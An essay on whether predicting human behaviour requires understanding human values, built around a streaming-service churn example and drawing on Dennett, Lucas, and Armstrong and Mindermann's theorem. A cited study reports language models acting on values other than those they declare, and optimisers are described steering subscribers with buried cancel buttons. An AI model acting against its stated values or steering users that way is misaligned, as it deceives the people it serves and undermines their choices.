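# Whether predicting human behaviour requires understanding human values, and whether narrow prediction is enough to do harm

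## The question and the terms it needs

Some research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that persuade people, sell to them, recommend things to them or deceive them. A common reassurance is that an AI can't manipulate people without predicting how they will react, and can't predict that without understanding what they want. On this view, an AI dangerous enough to manipulate people on a large scale would understand what they want, and so would not harm them by crudely misreading their wishes.

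The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a well-known version of this thought in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He was answering stories in which a machine told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. Pinker objected that such stories require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet prone to "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". On this view, the ability to interpret what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a related doubt in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). She found it odd that most discussions imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task and still lacks common sense.

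The reassurance conflates two questions: whether a system must understand human values to predict human actions, perhaps only a few of them, and whether it must understand those values before it can do harm or pursue a harmful goal. A yes to the first does not imply a yes to the second. It may be impossible to predict the whole of a person's life without knowing what that person cares about, but a swindler needs to predict only whether the person will sign a contract.

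### One forecast, three subscribers

Suppose a film-streaming service trains a model to predict only whether a subscriber will cancel in the next thirty days. Three subscribers have been paying for a year. Ana watches something most evenings and thinks the price is fair. Ben signed up for one series, finished it and forgot he was still paying. Carla wants to leave, but has twice looked for the cancel button and given up. The model correctly predicts that all three will stay. Distinguishing Ana's contentment from Carla's frustration would not have made these predictions more accurate.

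Firms routinely build such models, a practice called churn prediction. *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (Mufti, Hammad and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an on-demand car wash, built from 401,164 bookings by 101,765 customers. Customers pay per wash and have no subscription to cancel, so they count as lost after thirty days without a booking. The model uses forty figures about the previous thirty days, including the time since the last booking, the average payment and the share of bookings that failed. Its forecasts were right 87.6% of the time. Always forecasting a return would have been right about 60% of the time, because about 60% of the cases in the data were customers who came back. None of the figures records why customers stopped booking, such as whether they had sold the car, moved away or disliked the work. One group of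 figures is labelled "categorical preferences", but it contains details such as the payment method a customer used most often.

The cases of Ben and Carla are realistic too. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used card payments to ten large American subscription services to study what happened when subscribers' cards were replaced. Subscribers usually have to enter their billing details again when they get a new card, so the subscription ends unless they act. Cancellations jumped in those months at all ten services. The paper fitted two models to the data. In one, subscribers forget, and the average probability that they consider whether to cancel in an ordinary month is only 0.18. In the other, they pay full attention, but cancelling takes effort or annoys them. Each model reproduces the main patterns with three parameters per service, and the data cannot show which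 is right. Einav and colleagues think forgetting is the more likely cause, but call their evidence circumstantial. The estimated effect of this inertia on sellers' revenue is similar in both models, with an average increase of 87% in the forgetting model and 120% in the other. Even with about 635,000 subscriptions, they could describe very closely how people renew but could not tell whether those people were like Ben or like Carla.

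### Policy, values and the planner between them

A person's *policy* is what they would do in each situation, including situations that never come up. An ideal predictor would know the whole policy. Ana would pay in an ordinary month, renew when her card expires and perhaps leave if the price doubled. Ben would also pay in an ordinary month, but he would not renew when his card expires. A log of ordinary months contains only the behaviour that their policies share.

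*Values* are what a person wants or would endorse wanting. These can conflict, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but would rather not want it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on fitting AI to human values, found that most of them never define values and use preferences in their place. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. They fault both, because people often do not say what they really want and often do not choose rationally. In their account, Netflix began with customers' ratings of DVDs, then switched to measuring engagement and eventually retention, meaning whether people keep subscribing. Measured by retention, Ana, Ben and Carla all like the service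 equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give these notions a mathematical form. A *reward function*, R, is a stand-in for values that gives each action in each situation a score, in their case a number between −1 and 1. For Ana, paying for another month might score 0.6. For Ben it might score −0.4. A *planner*, p, is the process, rational or biased, that turns values into behaviour: it takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, written π, so that

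p(R) = π.

Ana has a sensible planner and a reward function that favours the service, while Ben has a reward function that disfavours it and a faulty planner that makes him forget to cancel. The two pairs produce the same payments every month. Carla's case is harder because her planner may be working perfectly. The obstacle is the website, and accepting a small charge may be a reasonable way to avoid an unpleasant half hour of searching.

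To infer people's wants from their behaviour, an observer has to work backwards from π to p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the policy completely. Such an observer already predicts perfectly and can learn nothing more by watching, yet many pairs of planner and reward function still fit, as a later section proves. Choosing among them takes a *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as a person's values or mistakes, which behaviour alone cannot supply. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. For Ben, the premise might be that paying for something one never uses is a mistake. This is not obvious, since some people gladly pay for a yearly membership to a museum they never visit.

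### Predictors and optimisers

A *behaviour predictor* is a model trained to forecast what people will do and scored only on the accuracy of its forecasts. A model that forecast a shopper's whole week, from the route to work to the contents of the basket, would be broad. A *narrow predictor* covers only a small set of actions, such as clicking, buying or cancelling. The streaming service's model is extremely narrow. *Distribution shift*, which can affect any predictor, is a change that puts it in situations unlike those in its training. In a mild case, Mufti and colleagues tested their car-wash model on later months without retraining it, and its accuracy fell from 87.6% but stayed above 83%.

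A system that acts has an *objective*, the quantity that its designers build or train it to increase. Typical objectives, according to Gorman and Armstrong, include getting a user to watch a video, click on a link or re-subscribe. An *optimiser* is the procedure that uses forecasts to choose the action that scores best on the objective. The streaming service's optimiser might compare four designs of the cancellation page and show the one on which the fewest people are likely to cancel. That would be *steering*, which means choosing what a person sees or receives so that they act in a way decided in advance.

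An optimiser needs more than a list of people likely to leave. Some of them will go whatever the company does. Others are what *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) calls "sleeping dogs", customers who cancel because contact from the company reminded them that they could. The optimiser therefore needs an estimate of the contact's effect, which is the probability that a person stays if contacted minus the probability that they stay if not. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), a study of mobile-phone customers, similarly warns that the patterns its model finds describe who leaves and do not establish that any intervention would keep them. Turning a predictor into an optimiser thus takes further data, but those data are also about behaviour, and the difference between two forecasts of whether Carla stays includes no term for what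 she wants.

A prediction does harm only when someone acts on it, or when it reaches people and changes what they do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a design for safe AI on this point. It distinguishes a system that predicts agents and the consequences of actions from an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects. The paper warns that rewarding a model in training for what its forecasts bring about can turn it into such an agent, and its guarantees do not cover people who put an honest predictor to harmful use. Even an accurate predictor can do harm when people use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that rations radiotherapy among end-stage cancer patients, using a model that forecasts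 survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts, so the hospital stops treating them, although their tumours respond best to radiation. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, much as the model forecast, and the model still scores well on the usual measure of how well it separates short survivors from long ones.

### Three meanings of "understanding values"

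The claim that a system understands values can mean at least three things. The information is *encoded* if the model contains a pattern that differs between Ana and Carla. It is *usable* if the company, or another part of the system, can extract an answer about who wants to leave and act on it. It is *motivating* if the system shows Carla the button because of what she wants. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, made much the same distinctions in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett pointed out that an AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. An AI that openly tells people which outcomes are good gives them judgments they can use. Barnett counted GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as roughly such a system, without claiming that it cared about human values.

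Experiments on language models show that a model can encode information without using it in its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, and because half the conclusions were valid, it scored exactly 50%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal states as input, and tested it on logical structures absent from the probe's training. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe ranked the valid one higher about 96 times in 100. Moving a single decision threshold was enough to make this information usable, raising the model's accuracy to 81%.

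The subject there was logic, so Villuri and colleagues had an answer key for training their probe. Values have no answer key until someone decides which of Ben's payments were mistakes, and that decision is a normative assumption. A probe also can't prove that a model uses a piece of information. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses, it measures only whether the information is available in the model.

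The connection between usable and motivating understanding is looser still. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas from Reddit, each with four possible actions that expressed different values, such as security or benevolence. Four language models averaged 88.7% correct when told to pick the action that fits a named value. Ten models also filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values and then chose freely among the actions. The values they declared and the values they acted on correlated at only 0.32. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 people who did the same, so the gap is not unique to machines, and a questionnaire and a dilemma may not measure quite the same thing. Still, skill at recognising what a value demands is a poor guide to which values will govern a choice.

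This makes the reassurance look weaker. An accurate forecast is at most evidence that a system encodes information about values, and a forecast as narrow as the streaming service's may not be even that. To avoid a crude misreading, the system must be able to use the information, and to treat people decently, it must also be motivated by it. Pinker himself insists on the gap between ability and motivation, arguing in the same article that being smart is different from wanting something. He makes the point against fears of power-hungry machines, but it is an equally good reason not to assume that smart machines will be kind. Later sections state which of the three meanings is at issue.

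### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can settle whether the idea of predicting people without any grasp of their desires is coherent, but not which sort of predictor engineers have built. Formal proof is more conclusive but covers fewer questions. It can show what no method could recover from behaviour, however much data the method had, but only under the proof's assumptions, and it does not measure how often the resulting ambiguity does damage in practice. Tests of models on human choices measure accuracy, sometimes under distribution shift, but high accuracy does not establish what a model has encoded to achieve it.

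Experiments on people can establish cause and effect. Researchers let a model choose what some participants see, leave others alone or give them random choices, and compare what the two groups do, though a short laboratory task differs from a year of payments. In a simulation, the programmer writes the users' values and can therefore measure exactly how well a system serves them, which is impossible in an experiment on people. How useful the result is depends on how closely the invented users resemble real ones. The record of deployed systems covers large numbers of real people, but in a working business the model, the objective and the staff's decisions all affect the outcome at once. Separating their effects takes internal documents or a chance event, such as a payment card expiring.

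## Philosophical arguments on whether prediction needs a grasp of desires

### Dennett's Martians

People often predict one another by considering what the other person believes and wants. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called this method the *intentional stance* and compared it with two others. In the physical stance, a predictor works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, the predictor ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, starting with basics such as food, comfort and survival. The predictor then expects the agent to pursue those desires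 in light of those beliefs.

Dennett went further, arguing that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the Dow Jones index's closing figure days ahead, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting anything. If people have beliefs and desires only because assuming so helps predict their behaviour, then perhaps they have none as far as the Martians are concerned.

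Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. In every case someone wants to buy the shares, and a list of particles doesn't show this common feature.

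In a story of Dennett's, a Martian who doesn't use beliefs and desires predicts human behaviour as well as a human does. The two compete after overhearing Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but with far more work, since it has to calculate, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. Dennett (1991) argued more generally in *Real Patterns* that predictions from physics are better than predictions from beliefs and desires, but usually require an impractical amount of computation.

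So the idea of predicting people without any notion of their desires is coherent. Dennett adds that the Martians could not lack the notion altogether, because beings who theorise and communicate must regard themselves and each other as having beliefs. But this concerns the Martians' dealings with one another, and does not make the notion necessary for predicting humans.

Real machines can't track every particle, however, so they have to find shortcuts. *Real Patterns* gives this idea an exact meaning. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to list. If the dots run ten black, ten white, and so on with a few exceptions, then the rule plus the exceptions takes fewer bits. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort. We can predict that someone will duck a flying brick by assuming that they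 see it coming and don't want it to hit them. Following the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles would be hopeless. Since nothing else describes so much behaviour so briefly, a predictor with limited computing power and a great deal of behaviour to cover is likely to end up with something like desires. This is the best support that Dennett's work offers to the reassurance.

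How far this applies depends on how much behaviour the predictor has to cover. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. Ana, the contented subscriber, might renew when her card expires, recommend the service to her sister and buy a bigger television, and her love of films connects all three. A model that forecasts only cancellations deals with a single kind of episode, so it has nothing to unify and may need no description of her beyond the number of days since she last logged in.

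The intentional stance can make a narrow forecast worse. Dennett's method starts by assuming perfect rationality and makes allowances afterwards. A rational person would not pay for a service he never uses, so the first forecast for Ben, who has forgotten his subscription, is that he will cancel. A cruder rule, that anyone who has paid for twelve months will pay for a thirteenth, correctly predicts that he will keep paying. Dennett concedes that nobody is "perfectly unforgetful" and that, because of such lapses, the method cannot predict some behaviour. He also thinks two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, both bet profitably on what she does, and still disagree about crucial cases, with no further fact to settle which account is right. If so, successful prediction would not identify a single set of desires. The next section gives mathematical proofs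 of this possibility.

### Reading minds and reading behaviour

Psychologists who study animals have long argued over a similar question: whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others see, know or want, or only follow rules about how others behave. In well-known experiments, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello made a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food that an experimenter had put in one of two cups. The subordinate often went for the food if the dominant animal had not watched the experimenter place it, but was more likely to hold back if its rival had watched. It was also bolder when the researchers replaced a dominant animal that had watched with another that had not. These results could mean that the subordinate knew what its rival knew.

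Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, pointed out that a simpler rule produces the same choices: leave the food alone if this particular rival was present and facing the food when it went into the cup. The rule refers to the rival's position and orientation, not to what it saw or knew.

They argued that better controls of the same kind would not help, for a reason that also applies to machines. An animal cannot perceive another's knowledge directly, so it has to infer the knowledge K from some observable cue C, such as a turned head. This means that K = f(C). If the animal then uses K to predict what its rival will do, the prediction is g(K) = g(f(C)), which is itself a rule that leads from the cue to the behaviour. Some behaviour-reader could therefore predict whatever a mind-reader can from the same cues. In a later paper, which Andrews discusses at length in *Chimpanzee Theory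 of Mind* (2005), Povinelli and Vonk describe the behaviour-reader as a database of kinds of behaviour and the statistical links between them. A mind-reader needs the same database and a further system.

The argument proves that the rule exists, but not that anyone could learn it. A behaviour-reader learns its rules from experience, so it can't use a cue that it has never seen anyone act on. A mind-reader may still be able to work out what the other individual sees. Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test that depends on this difference. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that it can see through the blue one but not the red one. It then meets people wearing such buckets for the first time. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it can't be relying on memories of how people in buckets behave. Andrews replied that Povinelli and Vonk's objection to other tests applies to this one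 too.

Tomasello and his colleagues pointed to the variety of the evidence. For example, chimpanzees follow a person's gaze around barriers, and if the person is staring at nothing, they look there and then back at the person's face. The philosopher Laura Danón describes a later proposal by Robert Lurz and Carla Krachun to test whether chimpanzees attribute inner goals to others. Twenty years after his book *Folk Physics for Apes*, Povinelli wrote that its optimism about detecting higher-order thought by experiment needed "considerable dampening".

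For the question about prediction, it is enough that a rule about which way the rival was facing would forecast the rival's behaviour well, whether or not any chimpanzee uses it. However, Povinelli and Vonk allow that reasoning about mental states might help in relatively new situations.

### Andrews on how people predict each other

In *Do Apes Read Minds?*, Kristin Andrews (2012) argues that people usually predict one another by reading behaviour, and that knowing someone's beliefs and desires is neither necessary nor sufficient to predict accurately what they will do.

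Andrews returns to the Gardners' telephone call to show that prediction doesn't require a grasp of desires. Mr Gardner has said that he will bring wine, and people generally do what they say they will, so anyone who knows this can predict that he will bring a bottle. Andrews suggests that the Martians would learn this rule after studying people a little and would stop calculating, and that adding a desire to keep promises would not make their forecasts more accurate. She predicts that a bank teller will hand over her money for the same reasons she predicts that a cash machine will, namely that both have done so before and that it is their function.

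Knowing a person's desires is also not sufficient for predicting what they will do. In her example, Curt stands before fifteen flavours of ice cream, rules out five and would enjoy any of the rest. An observer who knew exactly what Curt liked still couldn't say which of those ten he would order, whereas someone who knew only that he orders pistachio 80% of the time could make a good guess.

Andrews supports this with experiments from social psychology, in which people predict from the situation, from stereotypes, from character traits and from what they would do themselves. In one experiment that is a particular problem for the view that understanding comes first, Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave some people a lottery ticket and let others choose one, then asked how much they would sell it for. Those who had chosen asked for $6.29 on average, and the others for $1.60. Observers who watched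 a video of the procedure guessed $4.62 for the choosers and $3.47 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The observers presumably wanted much the same things as the ticket holders, but they failed to predict an effect that a table of past results would have shown. In another study, Timothy Wilson and Suzanne LaFleur asked students to predict whether they would be friendly to a fellow student. Those who first thought about their reasons predicted less accurately.

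Desires still play some part in prediction. A person who predicts others by asking "what would I do?" draws on their own desires, even if they never consider anyone else's. People can do without explicit mind-reading partly because they have so much in common, and a machine can't rely on that similarity. But a model trained on records of what customers did can rely on those records instead, as long as the customers keep behaving the same way.

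Andrews makes two concessions that bear on manipulation. She doubts that anyone could be a really successful used-car salesman without understanding what clients want and believe. She offers no evidence for this, but a persuasive AI is more like a salesman than a bank clerk. She also thinks people need to consider beliefs and desires in unusual situations, where habits and stereotypes don't help.

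### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas turned the problem of unfamiliar situations into the most serious argument for the other side. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Lucas attacked the way economists advised governments. They fitted statistical models to past data and then used them to forecast the effects of policies that no one had tried. In simplified form, such a model says that

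next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ),

where θ stands for a set of numbers estimated from the past. The adviser changes the policy, keeps θ as it was and reads off the result. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, and that these depend on the policy people expect. If λ is the rule that the government follows, the numbers are really θ(λ), and changing the rule changes them too.

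Lucas's best-known example is inflation. In the data of the time, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could increase employment by letting prices rise. Lucas argued that this pattern arose because producers mistook a general rise in prices for a rise in the relative price of their own goods, and so produced more. If a government kept inflation high on purpose, people would come to expect it and stop making this mistake, and the extra jobs would disappear. Economists concluded that forecasts of a new policy's effects should start from things the policy does not change, above all technology and people's preferences, and work out from these what people would decide under the new rules.

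The same trouble awaits the streaming service from the previous section. Suppose that it has always charged $10 a month and now plans to charge $13. Its model has never met another price, so it can't have learned what a higher one does, and it goes on predicting that everyone will stay. An economist who followed Lucas would model the decision itself. Let v be what a month of the service is worth to a subscriber, in dollars, and let h be the trouble of cancelling, also expressed in dollars per month. A subscriber who thinks about the matter stays as long as

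v + h ≥ price.

Carla, who has twice failed to find the cancel button, has a low v and a high h. A fourth subscriber, Dan, mildly enjoys the service and could cancel without much trouble. Ben thinks about his subscription only when something reminds him, such as an email about a new price. An unannounced one-click cancel button would reduce h to zero for everyone. The outcomes below use invented numbers.

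| Subscriber | v | h | $10, as before | $13, announced by email | $10, with a one-click cancel button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 1 | stays | stays | stays |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | stays | leaves | stays |
| Carla | 4 | 8 | stays | leaves | leaves |
| Dan | 11 | 1 | stays | leaves | stays |

The old records contain only outcomes at $10 with the old cancellation page, and the old model predicts these perfectly. After the price rise, it mispredicts what three out of four subscribers do.

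The table leaves out expectations, which were central for Lucas. Suppose the service starts offering half price to anyone who clicks "cancel". In the old records, clicking that button strongly predicted that someone was about to leave. Once Ana hears about the offer, she clicks it too, because she would like to pay $5 for something she values at $14. Clicks no longer predict departures as well because the company has started to act on them. A short trial of the discount might not reveal this, since subscribers need time to find out about the offer.

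### Familiar conditions and new interventions

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Povinelli, Vonk and Andrews mostly discuss forecasts of a few actions in familiar conditions, where a rule about behaviour is often enough. Lucas discusses forecasts under an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the conditions in which people act. The most general predictor would be able to forecast any action under any intervention.

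Lucas's critique applies even to models that cover few actions. The streaming service's model forecasts only one, and a three-dollar price rise is enough to make it fail. But its narrowness does make it easy to repair. A company with millions of subscribers can charge a random thousand of them $13 and count how many leave, whereas a government has only one economy and can seldom experiment on it.

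Such a trial doesn't measure anyone's values. Carla and Dan both leave once the price passes $12, because v + h is 12 for each of them, so the company can't use the trial to distinguish her frustration from his mild enjoyment. This behavioural threshold is all the company needs to forecast the effect of any other price it announces by email. For these forecasts, the company can use more causal detail where Lucas's followers would use tastes.

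But the price trial doesn't show the effect of the one-click button, which would make Carla leave and Dan stay. To forecast that, the company must either estimate v and h separately or run a second trial with the button, and it faces the same choice with each further change. It never needs to know v if it can test every change beforehand, but to forecast an untested change it needs something that stays the same from one change to the next. A good candidate is v, since it helps to explain how people respond to prices, buttons and reminders alike. Dennett makes a similar case with a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". Changing the colour of the letters would affect the crowd less than moving the sign from New York to Tokyo, where fewer passers-by would understand it. A forecaster who knows what the sign leads people to believe can anticipate both results without testing either change.

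Even v falls short of values in the full sense. Imagine a subscriber who watches until three every morning and wishes he could stop, but would still pay $14 a month. His row in the table would be identical to Ana's. But if the service offered to lock accounts at midnight, he might accept where she would not. A predictor that also had to cover this offer would need to encode that difference. By the same reasoning, a predictor that was right about every possible intervention would encode each person's whole policy, including much of the information that separates compulsion from enjoyment. It would still not identify which behaviour reflects what the person wants, and identifying that would take a normative assumption.

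A system that can predict human behaviour very generally is therefore likely to encode a good deal about human values, but it may not be able to use this information to judge what people want, let alone be motivated by it. Narrow prediction in familiar conditions does not require a system to encode this information at all. Experiments, described in a later section, are needed to show how well trained models cope with altered conditions.

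Manipulation falls between the two extremes. It always involves an intervention, since the manipulator changes what someone sees or hears. But a company that tests four cancellation pages on a large sample only has to predict one action under four conditions, and after the trial it has observed that action under all four. A swindler with one victim and one attempt can't practise on that victim, so Andrews's remark about car salesmen is more plausible in that case.

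### A person who took crying for a strategy

In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, the AI-safety writer Kaj Sotala tells a story which suggests that someone can get on well with people while badly misunderstanding them. Sotala once talked to someone with strongly psychopathic traits who reported feeling no emotional empathy. Until a rather late age, this person believed that people consciously used crying and other expressions of anguish as a social strategy to win sympathy. This person learned otherwise only after asking a romantic partner, who was crying in their arms, whether this was some kind of game. By their own account, they had until then been socially successful and even charismatic, while thinking everyone else was a bit of a manipulator.

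The story fits the idea that people can predict everyday behaviour adequately while misunderstanding the motives behind it. If crying reliably leads to comforting, someone who thinks of crying as a move in a game can still predict the comforting. But this is one unnamed person's recollection of their own past, retold by Sotala, and someone who sees social life as a game may not be the most reliable witness to it. No one measured how well this person predicted others, and their charm is weak evidence of it. They also had some notion of desire, since they thought, wrongly, that people who cried wanted sympathy. By Sotala's account, they later worked out a better explanation.

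## Formal results: the same behaviour fits many different values

Dennett thought that two observers could bet equally well on a woman's actions and still disagree about what she wants. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved something stronger about an observer who already knows a person's whole policy π. They call a pair (p, R) of planner and reward function *compatible* with that policy if

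p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Carla's behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. She wants to cancel her subscription but can't find the button, yet some planner would produce the same behaviour from Ana's love of films or from a desire to be billed.

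### Carla and the buried button

Strange compatible pairs are hard to dismiss as curiosities, because some are very easy to build from any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three, which they call *degenerate*. The first combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The second reverses both parts, with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the person does and a planner that always picks the lowest score. The third combines a reward of zero for everything with an indifferent planner, which follows the policy regardless of reward.

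Suppose Carla only ever faces two situations. She cancels if the streaming service shows her a cancel button, and stays if it hides the button in a menu. The table gives a sensible account of her and the three degenerate ones. All four predict both actions perfectly. The last two columns give the action that would be best for her if someone else could choose for her.

| Account of Carla | Reward function | Planner | Best for her, button visible | Best for her, button buried |
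|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 1 for cancelling, 0 for staying | takes the better action if it is easy, otherwise does nothing | cancel | cancel |
| Always right | 1 for what she does, 0 for the alternative | takes the action with the highest score | cancel | stay |
| Always wrong | −1 for what she does, 0 for the alternative | takes the action with the lowest score | stay | cancel |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | follows the policy whatever the scores | no difference | no difference |

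If Carla is frustrated, the service would help her by showing the button or cancelling for her. If she is always right, both pages suit her equally well and nobody should interfere. If she is always wrong, a helper should stop her from cancelling on one page and cancel for her on the other.

Reversing the frustrated account gives a fifth pair. Cancelling scores −1 and staying scores 0, and the planner takes the worse action if that action is easy and otherwise does nothing. On this account, Carla should stay in both situations, and the service helps her by hiding the button. A company could defend its menu in nearly these terms, by saying that she likes the service and cancels on impulse whenever she sees a button.

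More observations of Carla would not help. If the service raised its price and she left, each account would gain one more entry and fit as well as before.

An assistant that has to act without knowing which account is right can do badly. The usual measure is *regret*, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the chosen one earns. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose an assistant must cancel or keep Carla's subscription, and scores 1 for the choice she wants and −1 for the other. The wrong choice has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin scores 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever she wants. No other rule has a lower worst-case regret.

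These results show that a perfect forecast of behaviour can leave values completely undetermined, but not that good predictors lack information about values. The theorem assumes an observer that already has the forecast, however it was obtained. A model might well predict Carla's behaviour using an internal pattern that tracks her wish to leave, since desires compactly describe a great deal of behaviour. Such a model would encode information about her values, in the first section's sense. But its forecasts, however accurate, could not confirm that the pattern represents a wish to leave rather than an impulse she would disown.

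### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The frustrated account seems far more natural than the degenerate ones, so perhaps an observer could find it by looking for the simplest compatible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for Carla's real policy, covering everything she would ever do, is a million bits long. To build the always-right account, a programmer adds a few lines that run the policy, give 1 to the action it picks and 0 to the others, and then choose the action with the highest score. If those lines take 200 bits, the account needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The sensible account can't be much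 shorter than a million bits, because applying its planner to its reward function yields the policy, so a few extra lines would turn a program for the account into a program for the policy. The sensible account can therefore be simpler by a few hundred bits at most.

The general version replaces the few hundred bits with a constant c, an upper bound on how much the simple operations that turn one compatible pair into another can add to a program's length. The same constant covers reversing a pair, which takes only two minus signs. The pair (−p, −R) predicts whatever (p, R) predicts, and their complexities differ by at most c, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

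The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of Carla and every other account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, which expresses the basic operations briefly. They admit, however, that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

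The argument so far shows that degenerate accounts are about as simple as any account can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is a good deal more complex. One reason is that it must contain so much detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to specify the size of this bias in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate accounts need no such detail, because they treat a person as making no mistakes, or as making the same mistake every time.

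Another reason is that much of this detail is missing from the policy and depends on who is judging. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagree about which choice is rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. If the sensible account depends on such judgements, its program has to include them as well as everything needed to generate the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

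Critics have found a gap in the proof. It does not rule out that a pair of planner and reward function could be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If Carla's brain runs something like a planner on something like a reward function, the shortest program for her policy may contain both. The degenerate accounts would then need that whole program plus a few lines of their own, so they would be slightly longer than the sensible one.

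The critics also think that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and anyone can invent a degenerate physics with no starting conditions and one law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is not exact, because physicists who knew the outcome of every possible experiment could predict anything. An observer who knows what Carla would do in every possible situation still has to decide whether showing her the button would be kind.

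The critics' point is fair, but weaker than it seems. On the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's chances, so a sensible account ten bits shorter than its rivals would be about a thousand times as likely as each of them. But a different and equally reasonable language could shift the lengths by more than ten bits and favour the reversed account instead. An assistant would then choose whether to help Carla leave or keep her in based on a programming convention.

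Other definitions of simplicity also fail to rule out the degenerate accounts. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the indifferent account, which runs as fast as the policy, and the other two remain if the planner can read the reward function's code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not help either, because one could split all situations into two groups and use one degenerate account in each.

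### What the behaviour leaves out

Gorman and Armstrong express the theorem as an inequality:

H(R, p) > H(π).

Here H is *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty that an observer has about something, measured in bits. Whoever knows the reward function and the planner can work out the policy, just as whoever knows two numbers can work out their sum. The reverse does not hold, since a sum of seven could come from three and four or from five and two. Written out in full,

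H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the pair that remains after the observer learns the policy. It is greater than zero as long as the observer thinks that at least two compatible pairs might be true.

For example, suppose that subscribers are equally likely to want to leave or to stay, and that half of each group are rational while the other half always do the opposite of what they want. The four combinations of desire and rationality are equally likely, so an observer starts with two bits of uncertainty. Seeing a subscriber cancel removes one bit, because the subscriber must be either a rational person who wanted to leave or a perverse one who wanted to stay. But the observer has learned nothing about the subscriber's values, since the odds that this person wanted to leave are still even.

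If nine subscribers in ten are instead rational, the same cancellation means a 90% chance that the person wanted to leave. The change comes entirely from the assumption about planners. The company could not have got that assumption from its records, which would look the same in both cases because half of all subscribers cancel in each.

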